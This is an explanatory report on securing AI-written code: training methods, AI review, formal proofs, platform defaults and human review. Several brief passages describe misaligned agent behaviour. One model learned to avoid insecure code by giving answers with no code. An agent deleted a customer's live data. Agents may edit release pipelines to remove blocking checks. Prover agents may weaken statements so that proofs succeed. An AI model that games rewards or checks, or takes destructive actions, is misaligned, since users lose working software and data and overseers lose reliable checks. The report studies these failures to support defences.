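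GPT-5.6 Sol wrote the hints, with access to the security tests. There were four levels, each adding detail to the one before. For the zip importer, they might look like this:

| Level | What it adds | Possible hint for the importer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The type of flaw | Path traversal |
| 2 | The rule that must hold | Every file must stay inside the upload folder |
| 3 | A way to check | Unpack a hostile archive and look for files elsewhere |
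| 4 | A specific attack and the safe response | Reject an entry named `../../evil.sh` |

The first level barely improved security, while the fourth helped much more, so the main experiments used the fourth. Wang and colleagues conclude that the agent's main difficulty is turning a type of flaw into a concrete threat to the code it is writing, rather than knowing the type. This would explain why naming the type of weakness helped so little in Zhao and colleagues' tests on SusVibes.

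### What SecureVibe gained

The next table shows results for Qwen 3.5 35B on 100 PatchEval-Gen tasks and 420 AutoBaxBench tasks, averaged over three runs.

| Training | PatchEval-Gen functional | PatchEval-Gen joint | AutoBaxBench functional | AutoBaxBench joint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58.3% | 13.3% | 33.7% | 18.5% |
| Secure solutions only | 62.0% | 9.3% | 48.1% | 27.9% |
| The two coding tasks | 54.7% | 10.0% | 43.4% | 24.1% |
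| All four tasks | 62.0% | 12.7% | 47.7% | 32.2% |
| All four tasks, then rewards | 60.7% | 14.0% | 51.0% | 33.9% |
| All four tasks, then hints | 60.0% | 15.3% | 46.8% | 32.9% |

Comparing training on the two coding tasks with training on all four tasks gives better evidence of cause than the correlations did. Both training sets contained about 1,650 examples, but the four-task set included 205 examples of planning and testing. On AutoBaxBench, the model trained on all four tasks had a joint rate eight points higher than the model trained on the coding tasks alone. Of its working code, 68% was secure, compared with 55% for both the untrained model and the model trained only on coding. Practice at planning and testing therefore seems to help when an agent builds a new web application.

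The benefit was much smaller in existing projects. The best joint rate on PatchEval-Gen was two points above the untrained model's, or two tasks out of 100. Even that gain may be inflated. The paper describes both sets of tasks as held out, but its appendix gives the same task counts, 100 and 420, for training with rewards and hints. If these are the same tasks, the results in the last two rows partly reflect training on the test tasks.

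SusVibes and BaxBench are a fairer test because Wang and colleagues didn't train on either. The paper's abstract and introduction mix these results with the earlier ones and quote nine different gains:

| Gain (points) | What it measures | Training after the four tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 6.9 | Joint rate on BaxBench | Rewards |
| 4.8 | Joint rate, average of SusVibes and BaxBench | Hints |
| 11.5 | Joint rate on 78 SusVibes tasks with flaw types absent from training | Hints |
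| 7.1 | Joint rate on 140 BaxBench tasks with flaw types absent from training | Rewards |
| 8.23 | Joint rate, average of PatchEval-Gen and AutoBaxBench | Hints |
| 13.6 | Functional rate on SusVibes | Rewards |
| 10.9 | Functional rate, average of SusVibes and BaxBench | Rewards |
| 9.78 | Functional rate, average of PatchEval-Gen and AutoBaxBench | Rewards |
| 4.1 | General programming tasks (SWE-bench Verified) | None |

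The gains of 6.9 and 4.8 are the best guide to how much security improved on unfamiliar tasks. The largest gain, 13.6, was in working code. The training also didn't make the model worse at ordinary programming. Its score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing bugs in real projects, rose from 60.9% to between 63.4% and 65.0%, depending on the method.

Compared with training on the four tasks alone, adding hints lowered the functional rate by two points on PatchEval-Gen and by about one on AutoBaxBench. Wang and colleagues found that the hints sometimes made the model concentrate on security and neglect the feature. The drops are small compared with the variation between runs, and the model still wrote working code more often than before any training.

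### PurpCode, SecCoderX and GoodVibe

Papers on earlier methods reported much larger gains, but mostly on easier tests. *PurpCode* (Liu, Diwan and colleagues, 2025) first taught a model written security rules, such as using `safe_load` instead of `load` to read YAML files in Python. Using `load` is the Python version of the mistake Kimi-K3 made in the settings importer. *PurpCode* then used reinforcement learning on about 143,000 requests, with a code scanner, functional tests and AI judges to score the answers.

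With a simple pass-or-fail reward, the model learned to avoid insecure code by giving answers with no code, so Liu and colleagues gave such answers only 0.8 of the full reward. Coding agents can take the same shortcut in real work. Willison (2026) published an account in which GPT-6 Astra disabled a product's features to secure it and marked them to be turned back on after the fixes.

PurpCode raised a 14-billion-parameter model's share of secure code from 39.6% to 98.4% on CodeLMSec and from 64.9% to 76.6% on CyberSecEval. Both tests use scanners to judge the code, and CyberSecEval used the same scanner that supplied the rewards during training. On the Python part of CWEval, which also runs the code, the score rose only from 48% to 52%. All of that gain came from training the model on the rules, and reinforcement learning added nothing. The model may have learned to satisfy scanners more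 than to write code that resists attacks.

*Secure Code Generation via Online Reinforcement Learning with Vulnerability Reward Model* introduced SecCoderX, a method that replaces the scanner with an AI model trained to recognise vulnerabilities. It used 24,000 artificial requests covering 24 types of weakness. The requests had no functional tests, so the reward favoured answers similar in length and structure to the coding model's original ones. The AI scorer was also unreliable. Across four test sets, about 41% of the code it flagged was safe, and it missed about 19% of vulnerable code.

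SecCoderX's reported improvement of about 10% in secure, working code is a relative figure. On the paper's combined measure of security and functionality, three models with 3 to 7 billion parameters gained between 2 and 3.5 points. Two older methods lowered the same measure for all three models, because they made the code more secure but less functional or, in some cases, made it worse in both respects.

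SecCoderX also provides some evidence that models write insecure code because training doesn't reward security. When the researchers removed the security reward and kept the others, the share of code judged safe fell from 54.0% to 48.1%, almost the same as the untrained model's 47.6%. However, the model was small, and its other rewards were not functional tests.

*GoodVibe* (Thang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) changed only a small part of each model. It asked the model to judge whether pieces of code were secure, identified the internal units, or neurons, that most affected the answers, and trained those neurons on secure examples. Across six open models, the average share of code judged secure rose from 35.1% to 87.5% for C++ and from 59.3% to 76.0% for Java.

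For Java, asking the untrained models to write secure code raised their score to 75.0%, nearly matching GoodVibe, so training helped about as much as including a security reminder in every request. For C++, the models reached only 51.6% with the reminder, so training helped considerably more than the reminder did. But a very small AI model judged the security of the code, and Thang and colleagues tested only short programs. They excluded flaws that depend on several files or on how someone runs the software, which are among the hardest for a coding agent to foresee.

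### What OpenAI and Anthropic have published

The companies behind the leading models say much more about training and testing models to find flaws than about training them to avoid writing flaws. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.3‑Codex* (2026) describes the model as the first that OpenAI directly trained to identify software vulnerabilities, but doesn't mention training it to write secure code. Being able to find flaws doesn't guarantee that a model will avoid writing them. In Sun and colleagues' tests, agents wrote flaws without giving a warning, but could identify most of them when asked.

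OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) says that reinforcement learning teaches the model to reason, try different strategies and recognise its mistakes, but its account of training doesn't say whether secure code is rewarded. In its account of training, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 covers data sources, filtering and the values that Anthropic wants Claude to have, but not secure coding.

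The companies' published security scores, too, mostly measure how well models find or exploit flaws. Anthropic tests cyber capability with ExploitBench, OSS-Fuzz, ExploitGym and a test based on the Firefox browser, all of which are of this kind. The document that reports these tests also has a section called "Secure and defensive coding", but lists it under tests of safeguards against misuse rather than tests of capability.

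A model's scores for attacking software can rise quickly without a matching improvement in the security of the code it writes. Veracode's *GPT-5.6 Sol Shows Why a Better Model Isn’t a Uniformly Safer Model* cites OpenAI's report that ExploitBench scores rose from 47.9% for GPT-5.5 to 73.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but warns that this doesn't measure secure coding. In Santos de Moura and colleagues' tests, GPT-5.6 Sol wrote working but insecure code slightly more often than GPT-5 did.

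OpenAI and Anthropic may reward secure code in training without saying so. That could help explain Claude Fable 5.2's high score on SusVibes, but so could better general reasoning or the changes to the test. Outsiders can't tell these explanations apart without details of the training.

### Would the same training help the leading models?

Training could plausibly teach agents to think about security unasked. About 1,650 examples and some further practice made a 35-billion-parameter model write more secure code, so a company with far more data and computing power might achieve more. A one-sentence reminder greatly improved the security of GPT-5.6-Sol's code, which suggests that training could draw out abilities the model already has. Stronger models should also produce secure code more often during training, giving the reward more good attempts to reinforce.

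But no published experiment has applied SecureVibe to a leading model. GPT-5.6 Sol already planned for hidden dangers more than twice as often as Qwen, so it may have less to gain from this training. SecureVibe's student also learned from stronger models, with MiniMax M2.7 supplying the examples and GPT-5.6 Sol supplying the hints. A company training the best model has no stronger one to provide these, although it could give its own model the answers and have it write the hints.

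The supply of suitable tasks also limits this training. The reward requires a known flaw, a working copy of the software, and tests that can expose the flaw. PatchEval, the collection behind PatchEval-Gen, has 1,000 vulnerabilities, but only 230 came with software ready to run. Wang and colleagues had 200 left after removing those that also appeared in SusVibes.

Training tasks are scarcest for some of the flaws that agents most need to learn about. Six leading agents almost never avoided information exposure or server-side request forgery in Wu and colleagues' benchmark. Only eight of the 200 PatchEval-Gen tasks involve sensitive information and 27 involve forged requests, while AutoBaxBench has no tasks of either kind. Tests for such flaws are hard to write when the correct behaviour depends on what the software's owner wants to keep private.

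If agents could learn only the flaws in their training tasks, this shortage would be a serious obstacle. SecureVibe's results on unfamiliar flaws are the best reply. Wang and colleagues separately examined tasks involving types of weakness that appeared in neither training set:

| Joint rate on tasks with new flaw types | SusVibes (78 tasks) | BaxBench (140 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 7.7% | 10.7% |
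| All four tasks | 12.8% | 13.6% |
| All four tasks, then rewards | 15.4% | 17.9% |
| All four tasks, then hints | 19.2% | 13.6% |

On SusVibes, hints raised the number of working, secure solutions from 6 to 15, a statistically significant gain. This was partly because the model wrote more working code, but the share of that code that was secure also rose, from 38% to 50%. On BaxBench, rewards raised the secure share from 34% to 45%, while hints did not change it. The model must have learned something more general than how to avoid the listed flaws.

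How far the training generalizes is less certain. A weakness counted as new if its exact number in the CWE catalogue was missing from training, even if a closely related one was present. Wang and colleagues attribute the progress on dangerous file uploads partly to their similarity to path traversal, which the training covered. The training and test tasks also had similar formats. The results are therefore stronger evidence of transfer to related flaws than of transfer to a real customer's unfamiliar business rules.

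Training might achieve more if it scored the agent's threat model as well as how its code behaves. An agent could then get credit for foreseeing an attack even if it failed to write a working defence, which would help on tasks where nearly every attempt fails. In SecureVibe, Wang and colleagues checked plans against the right type of flaw when they selected examples for fine-tuning, but they based the later reward on the code alone.

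Such a score would have to cover more than the category of flaw, because the category alone barely helped in the experiments with hints. It would also have the scoring problems described in the previous section, such as how to penalise long lists of irrelevant threats.

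## Can checks outside the model catch what it misses?

Checks on the finished code could catch some of the flaws that training doesn't prevent, even if agents never get much better at foreseeing attacks. The main kinds are AI review, mathematical proof, and rules that a platform enforces on every app it hosts. Each needs some way to tell a flaw from behaviour the owner wants, and which flaws it can catch depends largely on how it does this.

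### AI review of finished code

In February 2026 Anthropic launched Claude Code Security, an automated code-testing tool, according to Axios' *Mozilla fixes 22 security flaws flagged by Anthropic's AI* (2026). Like OpenAI's Codex Security, it looks for vulnerabilities and proposes patches. Anthropic later released Claude Security to enterprise customers in public beta, Help Net Security's *Anthropic* reports. The most detailed account of what Claude can find comes from a separate project with Mozilla, the maker of Firefox.

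Anthropic gave Claude Opus 4.6 old versions of Firefox, and the model reproduced a high percentage of their known vulnerabilities. Some of these may have been in its training data, so the researchers then had it search the current version for new ones. It reported the first after twenty minutes. Over two weeks, it scanned nearly 6,000 C++ files and produced 112 reports, which included 22 vulnerabilities. Mozilla rated 14 of them as high severity, equal to almost a fifth of the high-severity vulnerabilities it fixed in 2025.

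Mozilla had asked for every input that crashed the browser, whether or not it seemed to matter for security, so most of the other 90 reports were not false alarms in the usual sense. Axios reports that Mozilla fixed more than 100 bugs in all.

In an example from earlier work, Anthropic describes how Claude searched for security flaws in Ghostscript, a program that processes PDF files. Claude first fed the program unusual inputs (fuzzing) and then read through the code, but neither approach worked. Claude then read the project's history and found an old change that had fixed a security problem. It looked for other places that called the same function, found one without the fix, and built a file that crashed the program there.

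Anthropic has since applied its models to hundreds of open-source projects and paid outside security firms to check some of the results. The May figures below come from Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* and cover only Claude Mythos Preview. The November figures come from Anthropic's (2026) public dashboard and also include other Claude models.

| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
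|---|---|---|
| Possible vulnerabilities found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Checked by outside firms | 1,900 | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real | 1,726 (90.8%) | 6,009 (94.2%) |
| Reported to the software's maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Patched | 97 | 629 |

A false alarm rate of about 6% is low, but it applies only to the findings that the firms checked. Anthropic prioritized those that seemed most serious, so they were not a random sample. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) says that the confirmed findings also include duplicates and bugs that the maintainers don't intend to fix, for example because the attack falls outside the project's threat model. The rate also doesn't measure how many vulnerabilities the models missed.

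The limiting factor is now the people who check and fix reported vulnerabilities. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) describes the company's capacity to check findings as the bottleneck, and maintainers had patched only about one in eight of the reported vulnerabilities by November. A vibe coder has no security firm or maintainer to sort real findings from false ones, so a reviewing agent would have to confirm the vulnerabilities it finds and fix them itself.

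Anthropic found that Claude worked best when it could check its work with another tool. For a patch, the tool should confirm that the original attack now fails and that the program still works as intended. Even then, Anthropic advises maintainers to review the patch as closely as they would one from any outside contributor.

### Why crashes are easier to find than leaks

About two-thirds of the 95 CVE records on Anthropic's dashboard of published vulnerabilities are for memory errors. Only one is for server-side request forgery, and none is labeled as information exposure. Agents almost never avoided these last two types in Wu and colleagues' benchmark.

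This is partly because many of the chosen projects are written in C or C++, where memory errors are common. Memory errors are also easy to confirm, which VentureBeat reports is why Anthropic's researchers concentrated on them in an earlier search. If a file makes a program write outside its own memory, a monitoring tool can detect it, whatever the program is for.

Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) defines a logic bug as behaviour that conflicts with the implicit rules for how the software should work. Such bugs rarely cause the failures that automated tools detect; a page that shows someone else's private photos, for example, doesn't crash. The researchers tried four ways of using AI models to find logic bugs, and the simplest methods worked best. Particle.news' *Mozilla Fixes 22 AI-Discovered Firefox Vulnerabilities, 14 Rated High, in Version 148*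 also mentions logic errors in Firefox that Claude found and fuzzing had missed.

AI review can therefore find more than crashes, but the reviewer needs some sign of what the software is meant to forbid. The dashboard's one case of request forgery was in Mastodon, a social network, which already had a defence against it. Claude found that an attacker could get around the defence with the address `::`, which on many systems leads back to the server itself. Another finding was a flaw in Gitea, a code-hosting program, that let someone with access to one project take data from others. In both cases, the developers had already decided what to forbid, so the reviewer could look for gaps in the enforcement. If the agent that wrote a vibe-coded app never considered the danger, the app would have no such defence for a reviewer to compare with the code's behaviour.

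### Finding a flaw the same model has just written

Models have improved much faster at finding vulnerabilities than at writing secure code. Anthropic reports that the best scores on the CyberGym benchmark rose from under 20% at the start of 2025 to over 85% in 2026. The same model can write insecure code and still be good at finding the flaws in it. In Sun and colleagues' study, agents recognised most of the flaws they had just written.

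This is partly because the two requests direct the model's attention differently. An agent building a feature is trying to satisfy the user and pass its tests, while a reviewer only has to check whether the program is secure. The reviewer can also read the whole program, instead of predicting how the unwritten parts will behave, and run attacks against it.

Writing secure code is also harder than finding flaws. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a program has 20 places where a flaw could occur and an agent handles each one safely 95% of the time. If the mistakes are independent, the chance that the whole program is free of flaws is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. A reviewer with the same skill could build up an impressive list by finding most of the flaws in many such programs, but to make any one program secure, it would have to find every flaw in it.

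A second review by the same model can catch an oversight, but it is less likely to supply knowledge the model lacks. The agents in Sun and colleagues' experiment missed about 30% of their flaws even when asked whether the code had any bugs. Another review would help more if it missed different flaws. If one reviewer finds 70 of 100 flaws, a second with the same success rate would find 21 of the remaining 30 if its mistakes were unrelated to the first's, but none if it missed exactly the same flaws.

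Two reviews by one model probably fall between these extremes. Different models secured different tasks in Wu and colleagues' benchmark, so a reviewer from another company might catch more. But on more than half of the tasks, all six models failed, which suggests that models from different companies share many blind spots. The benchmark tested how models write code, though, and their blind spots could overlap less when they review it.

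Some projects already use one agent to do the work and another to check it. Andrews and Zhang are translating CPython, the program that runs most Python code, into a language for mathematical proofs. They accept an agent's work on a function only after a second agent has checked it (*Formalizing CPython*, 2026). To find out how much a separate checker helps, researchers could have several models review the same code, including some that each model wrote, and compare which flaws each one missed.

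### What a proof establishes

A test tries particular inputs, whereas a formal proof can cover every possible input. For the zip importer from the first section, a useful property to prove would be:

For any archive, the importer writes entries only to locations inside `/srv/app/imports`.

A person or an AI model can write a proof, in a formal language, that the code is correct. A small program called a proof checker then confirms that each step follows from the definitions and the earlier steps. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, argues that this makes writing proofs an ideal job for AI, because the checker rejects an invalid proof and the model has to try again. He would rather have an AI prove its code correct than have people review it.

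The proof would rule out every form of path traversal, including tricks that nobody has thought of yet. But it would cover only where files land, so the settings importer that Kimi-K3 wrote could have the proven property and still let a marked entry create objects of an attacker's choosing. An importer that never writes any files would also have the property.

Until recently, proving real software correct took too much work for most projects. The best-known example is seL4, the small core of an operating system. Verifying its 8,700 lines of C took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof, according to *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025).

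In October 2026 Anthropic and the company Theorem reported that Claude had proved security properties for 123 open-source libraries, in Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026). All the libraries were part of OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that fuzzes open-source software. Each already had at least one small test program that feeds data into the library, and these test programs made the proofs possible without anyone having to write a specification from scratch:

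1. Software converted each fuzzing test into a formal statement. Instead of trying many inputs, the statement covered all inputs up to a set size.
2. Claude tried to prove the statement for the compiled program, which is the version that a processor runs.
3. If it found a bug that made the statement false, it could write a patch first and then prove the repaired version.

The proofs cover 239 of these test programs. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) says they show that each program exits normally, without a crash, memory error or failed internal check, on any input under 64 MB. The proofs total about 180 million lines, according to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a Russian news report. Claude also found hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, including a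 memory error in libexpat, a library for reading XML files.

The comparison with seL4 makes the drop in cost look larger than it is, because the seL4 proof shows that the code does exactly what its specification describes, while the new proofs show only that the test programs don't fail in certain ways. A library could therefore pass while returning wrong answers or revealing secrets. Even so, an AI model has now produced proofs for far more existing software than experts could have covered by hand.

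### What lies outside a proof

The 64 MB limit could exclude real attacks. One flaw on Anthropic's dashboard is in wolfSSL, a library for encrypted connections. A counter returned to zero after about 4 GB of data, which allowed an attacker to forge the code that shows a message is genuine. A proof limited to 64 MB would not cover a message that large. The forgery wouldn't crash the program, so even a proof without the size limit could miss it.

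The proofs also apply to a mathematical model of the computer. Anthropic's proofs assume a RISC-V processor, but most servers use x86 processors, whose instructions are harder to model. A compiler produces different instructions for each type, so a proof for one doesn't automatically apply to the other. This limitation may not last long. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) reports a proof covering everything an ordinary x86 Linux program does as it runs. According to TWiT.tv's *What Is Formal Code Verification and Why Does it Matter* (2026), Google DeepMind has also built AlphaProof Code, a system for proving properties of compiled code.

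A program called lean-zip shows how an attack can avoid the proved part of a program altogether. Ten AI agents wrote this compression software and proved parts of it correct in the language Lean. One of their main theorems states that, for any data under one gigabyte,

> decompress(compress(data)) = data

The theorem guarantees that decompressing an archive returns the original data, but it covers only archives that lean-zip itself compressed. An attacker can build an archive without lean-zip.

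In *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, the programmer kirancodes describes removing the proofs from lean-zip and having a Claude agent attack the remaining code. In more than 105 million fuzzing runs, the agent found no memory errors in lean-zip's own code, a very good result for a program of this kind. But it did find two bugs in code that the proofs didn't cover.

The first was in the code that reads an archive's list of files, a part of lean-zip the agents had never verified. A 156-byte archive could list the size of its contents as several exabytes (billions of gigabytes). The program tried to set aside that much memory and crashed.

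The second was in Lean's own runtime, the supporting software that every Lean program needs. To store *n* bytes, the runtime sets aside 24 + *n* bytes, calculated using 64-bit numbers, which return to zero after 2⁶⁴ − 1. If the size stated in an archive is the largest possible, *n* = 2⁶⁴ − 1, the sum is 2⁶⁴ + 23, which becomes 23. The runtime then sets aside only 23 bytes and can write past the end of them. Every proof in Lean had relied on the assumption that the runtime was correct.

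### Proving the wrong thing

AI can also write the statements to be proved, but it often gets them wrong in ways that a proof checker can't detect. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) gives an example in which a model had to formalise a deliberately false step: if 3ˣ = 5, then 3ˣ⁺² = 51. The correct answer is 45. The model wrote a version that required *x* to be a whole number. No whole number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, so the "if" part is never true, and the false statement becomes provable.

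The same could happen with the importer. An agent struggling to prove that files stay in the folder could add the assumption that no path contains two dots. The proof would then succeed, but it wouldn't cover the attack. Tolmach and Klaus point out that an agent rewarded for completing proofs has an incentive to weaken the statement in this way. They work for a company that sells verification services, but the studies they cite support the concern. In one, an agent produced valid Lean for 89.5% of a set of mathematical statements, but only 60.5% of the results had the right meaning. In another, AI judges missed a quarter of the faults in AI-written specifications.

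Experts make such mistakes too. Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026) used agents running three models to audit CLEVER, a benchmark for writing code with proofs. They found arguable errors in 80 of its 161 reference specifications, all of which the benchmark's creators had accepted. A vibe coder who doesn't read code is unlikely to notice an error in a formal specification, so an easily produced proof could make them more confident without protecting them much.

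The no-crash proofs largely avoid this difficulty because hardly any program is supposed to crash. The same statement works for hundreds of libraries, but a rule like "Only the right people can see this album" has to be worked out again for each app.

### Safe defaults and fixed rules

Jha and colleagues find that most proposed defences for vibe coding rely on a model's judgement. A platform that hosts vibe-coded apps can instead enforce some rules itself, whatever the agent writes. Three common types of rule deny access unless someone grants it, keep secrets out of the code, and block a release when a scan finds a problem.

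Denying access by default is especially useful with a coding agent because it turns a security mistake into an ordinary bug, which agents are good at noticing. Suppose the picture website from earlier adds private albums, and the agent forgets to write the rule for who can see them. If the database shows every album unless a rule forbids it, the site will seem to work while exposing the private albums to everyone. With access denied by default, the page will be empty instead, and the agent can correct the mistake once a user complains or a test fails.

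However, the quickest way to fill the empty page is a rule that lets everyone see everything, the kind of choice GLM-5.3 tended to make in Wu and colleagues' tests. A default that forces the agent to decide who gets access therefore can't ensure that it decides correctly.

A 2025 vulnerability record, CVE-2025-48757, describes apps built with the vibe-coding platform Lovable whose weak database rules let strangers read or change the data. Lovable disputed the record, arguing that customers are responsible for protecting their own apps' data. Another platform, Replit, began separating test databases from live ones in July 2025, after its agent deleted a customer's live data. That change limits the damage an agent can do while it works, but doesn't make the finished app harder to attack. Neither case provides a measured effect on security, but a platform could measure the effect of changing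 its defaults by comparing apps built shortly before and after the change.

Other defaults need no decision from the agent. Log injection, which models have barely learned to prevent, usually works by inserting a line break so that the attacker's text looks like a new log entry. A logging tool that replaces line breaks in every value would stop this in all the apps that use it. A hosting platform could also block an app's requests to internal machines, which would protect the picture website even if the agent did nothing to prevent request forgery. Apps that need to make such requests would require an exception.

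To keep secrets out of code, the platform stores passwords and keys separately and supplies them when the app runs, and a scanner searches the code for anything that looks like a key. This addresses hard-coded passwords, but not flaws like the one in syft, where the password was never in the code.

A release gate can't stop flaws that its scanner misses. Santos de Moura and colleagues cite a study of Copilot's code in which a scanner caught far fewer flaws than people did. The agent also must not be able to change the gate. Jha and colleagues note that highly autonomous agents can edit the automated pipelines that test and release software, so an agent trying to finish a task might be able to remove the check that blocks it.

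Strict rules can also break apps. In the small BaxBench experiment described earlier, written security requirements prevented some attacks but made more apps fail their functional tests. A platform that blocks too much gives its users a reason to turn the rules off.

### Which flaws these checks could cover

Whether a check can replace foresight depends on how much the check has to know about the particular app.

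| Type of flaw | What a check could look for in any app | What it would still need to know |
|---|---|---|
| Memory safety | A crash or a write outside the permitted memory | Almost nothing |
| SQL injection | A user's text inside a database command | Almost nothing |
| Deserialization | A reader that can create any type of object | Whether the app needs particular types |
| Path and file handling | A file outside the app's own folder | Which folders users may reach |
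| Server-side request forgery | A request to an internal address | Whether any such request is legitimate |
| Access control | Data with no access rule | Who should have access |
| Information exposure | Text in the format of a known type of key | Which other values are secret, and from whom |

Checks could therefore prevent most memory errors and many injection flaws even if agents get no better at anticipating threats. They could also stop the usual forms of path traversal and request forgery if platforms adopted strict defaults and users accepted some inconvenience. Stopping request forgery would be a large gain because agents rarely prevent it themselves.

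The most impressive results so far, from Firefox and the 123 libraries, mostly concern memory errors in C and C++, so they matter less for vibe coding. Agents already avoided memory errors more often than any other type of flaw, and a typical web app in JavaScript or Python rarely has them in its own code because those languages manage memory automatically. Such an app still benefits when the libraries and browsers it relies on become safer, but its own flaws are more likely to involve access and private data.

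To catch a flaw caused by missing information, a check needs the information the agent lacked. For example, a prover could show that only an album's owner can open it, and a reviewer could find a page that breaks this rule, but only after someone has decided that albums are private. If the app's owner never mentions this and the agent never asks, the code, the tests and the proof can all be based on the wrong rule.

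## When could an agent's code be trusted without close review?

In close review, a competent person reads each change for security problems before anyone uses it. One benefit is that the reviewer might notice that nobody has decided who may see an album, and ask. How much a project would lose without close review depends on how often people do it now and how many flaws they catch.

### How often people review agents' code

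Most of the public evidence comes from open-source projects on GitHub, where contributors propose changes as pull requests that other people can comment on before someone merges them. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) examined 33,596 pull requests by AI agents and found no recorded review for 61% of them. Many of the rest had a review only from another AI. By the paper's counts, a person took part in reviewing about 16% of the total.

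That figure says as much about the projects as about the agents. In projects with pull requests from both agents and people, Duma and colleagues' counts give similar rates of human involvement:

| Pull requests in the same projects | Written by agents | Written by people |
|---|---|---|
| No recorded review | 28.9% | 34.5% |
| Reviewed only by AI | 41.0% | 34.7% |
| A person took part in the review | 30.1% | 30.8% |

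But about 26% of people's comments on agents' work were instructions to an agent, such as an order to fix a failing check, compared with under 2% of their comments on human work. Some of the other comments were brief, such as "thanks", so a person's involvement doesn't mean that they read the code closely. Someone can also read a change carefully without leaving a comment.

Human review of agents' code may have become more common since then. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) found that the share of agents' merged pull requests that no person had reviewed fell from over 50% in mid-2025 to about 14% in early 2026, roughly the rate for human work. However, in 40.1% of cases the only person who examined an agent's pull request was the developer who had started the agent. The equivalent figure for human work was 21.5%. The paper found that whether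 agents' code gets more or less independent review than people's code depends on whether that developer counts as an independent reviewer. It also cites a study that found the opposite trend within individual reviewers, who approved more and commented less over time.

Whose account an agent uses can also affect whether its code is merged without approval. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) compared pull requests in five projects where almost all the agents' work came from Devin, a coding agent with its own account. Maintainers merged 41% of the agents' pull requests and 80% of people's. Once someone else had approved a pull request, the rates were almost the same, at 95% and 96%. Much of the gap arose because human authors often merged their own work without approval. When an agent works through a developer's account, the developer can also merge the agent's code without approval.

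None of these records show how carefully anyone read the code. *Who Approved This?* (2026), a study of a fintech startup, asked the company's two engineers whether they read every changed line an agent had written.

### How well people spot flaws

The best-known experiment on the security of AI-assisted code, by Perry and colleagues, predates ChatGPT. According to *The Impact of AI-Assisted Development on Software Security* (2026), they gave security-related tasks to 47 students and professionals. Participants with an AI assistant wrote less secure code than those without one. *From Preventive to Reactive* (2026) notes that the participants with an assistant were also more likely to believe their code was secure. The assistant ran on an early version of OpenAI's Codex, so the result is now mainly of historical interest, although papers on vibe coding still cite it often.

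A later study of programming in C, cited by Jha and colleagues, found a smaller effect. In *Understanding the Impact of AI Code Assistants on Security API Usage* (2026), 44 professional developers worked on security tasks with and without GitHub Copilot. Copilot helped them write working code, but nobody produced a fully secure solution with or without it. The participants knew that the researchers would assess security, yet many didn't realise that their code was insecure. Overconfidence therefore also appeared among these professionals, but AI can't be the only reason for the insecure code.

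These experiments tested people writing code with an assistant, which is a different task from reviewing an agent's finished work. None of them measured what share of an agent's flaws a competent reviewer would catch.

Jha and colleagues give two reasons, besides the habit of approving requests automatically, to expect reviewers to miss more flaws as they rely more on agents. Fluent explanations and tidy code can look more reliable than they are, and developers who stop writing security-critical code may lose the skill to judge it. Warnings help less as people get used to them. Asking users to justify a decision before they accept an AI's suggestion has reduced overreliance in other settings, but researchers have not adequately tested this with coding agents.

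Finding a flaw also helps only if someone fixes it. SC Magazine UK reports that in a survey by the security vendor Checkmarx, 75% of firms said they frequently or sometimes released code they knew was vulnerable.

Many vibe coders can't review the code themselves. Unless they hire an expert, nobody reviews it, so any automatic check that catches even a few flaws is an improvement. Jha and colleagues conclude that these users need secure defaults and checks that run before an application goes online.

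### What a person approves at each level of autonomy

Even someone who can read code has to see it at the right time. Jha and colleagues define six levels of autonomy by what an agent can do without permission and what a person must still approve.

| Level | What the agent does | What a person approves |
|---|---|---|
| L0: Autocomplete | Suggests the next words or lines | Every suggestion |
| L1: Guided generation | Writes pieces of code in answer to prompts | Whether to copy each piece into the project |
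| L2: Multi-file editing | Proposes edits across the project | Each set of changes |
| L3: Tool-using agent | Runs commands and tests, and installs packages | Individual commands or risky steps |
| L4: Autonomous agent | Plans, writes, tests and submits changes by itself | The finished outcome, such as a pull request or a live app |
| L5: Self-directed agent | Starts maintenance and improvements by itself | The policies that govern the agent, and exceptions |

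Jha and colleagues judge that the worst harm from insecure code stays within the project up to L3, but can reach the live system that people use at L4.

Suppose an agent adds private albums to the picture website and writes a rule that lets every member see every album. At L2, the owner gets a list of changes that includes the rule, and a competent reader could reject it. At L4, the owner may see only the finished site. They open their own album, find their pictures and approve the result. This test can't reveal the flaw, because the owner should be able to see that album.

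Close review is still possible at L4. If the agent produces a pull request, a person can read all of it before merging, though it may contain thousands of lines. The danger is greatest when the agent produces an app that is already online.

The levels also describe what a person can approve, which may be more than they read. Karpathy accepted every change without looking at it, and someone who does that at L2 has no more protection than at L4.

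Greater autonomy also makes a user's shortcuts more dangerous. Jha and colleagues describe developers who, under time pressure, ask an agent to ignore a security certificate or to make a failing check pass. At L1, a person still has to put the change into the project, but at L4 the agent may apply it directly to the live system, where a temporary workaround can become permanent.

### Matching review to risk

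If agents write code faster than people can review it, people can't review all of it closely. Jha and colleagues propose quick checks for routine updates and closer scrutiny for changes to login, cryptography, infrastructure and the pipelines that test and release software. Rules about who can access what also warrant closer scrutiny, since broken access control was the largest category of flaw in the audit of 200 vibe-coded apps that Jha and colleagues cite. They suggest that platforms could also give agents more autonomy for routine work than for risky work.

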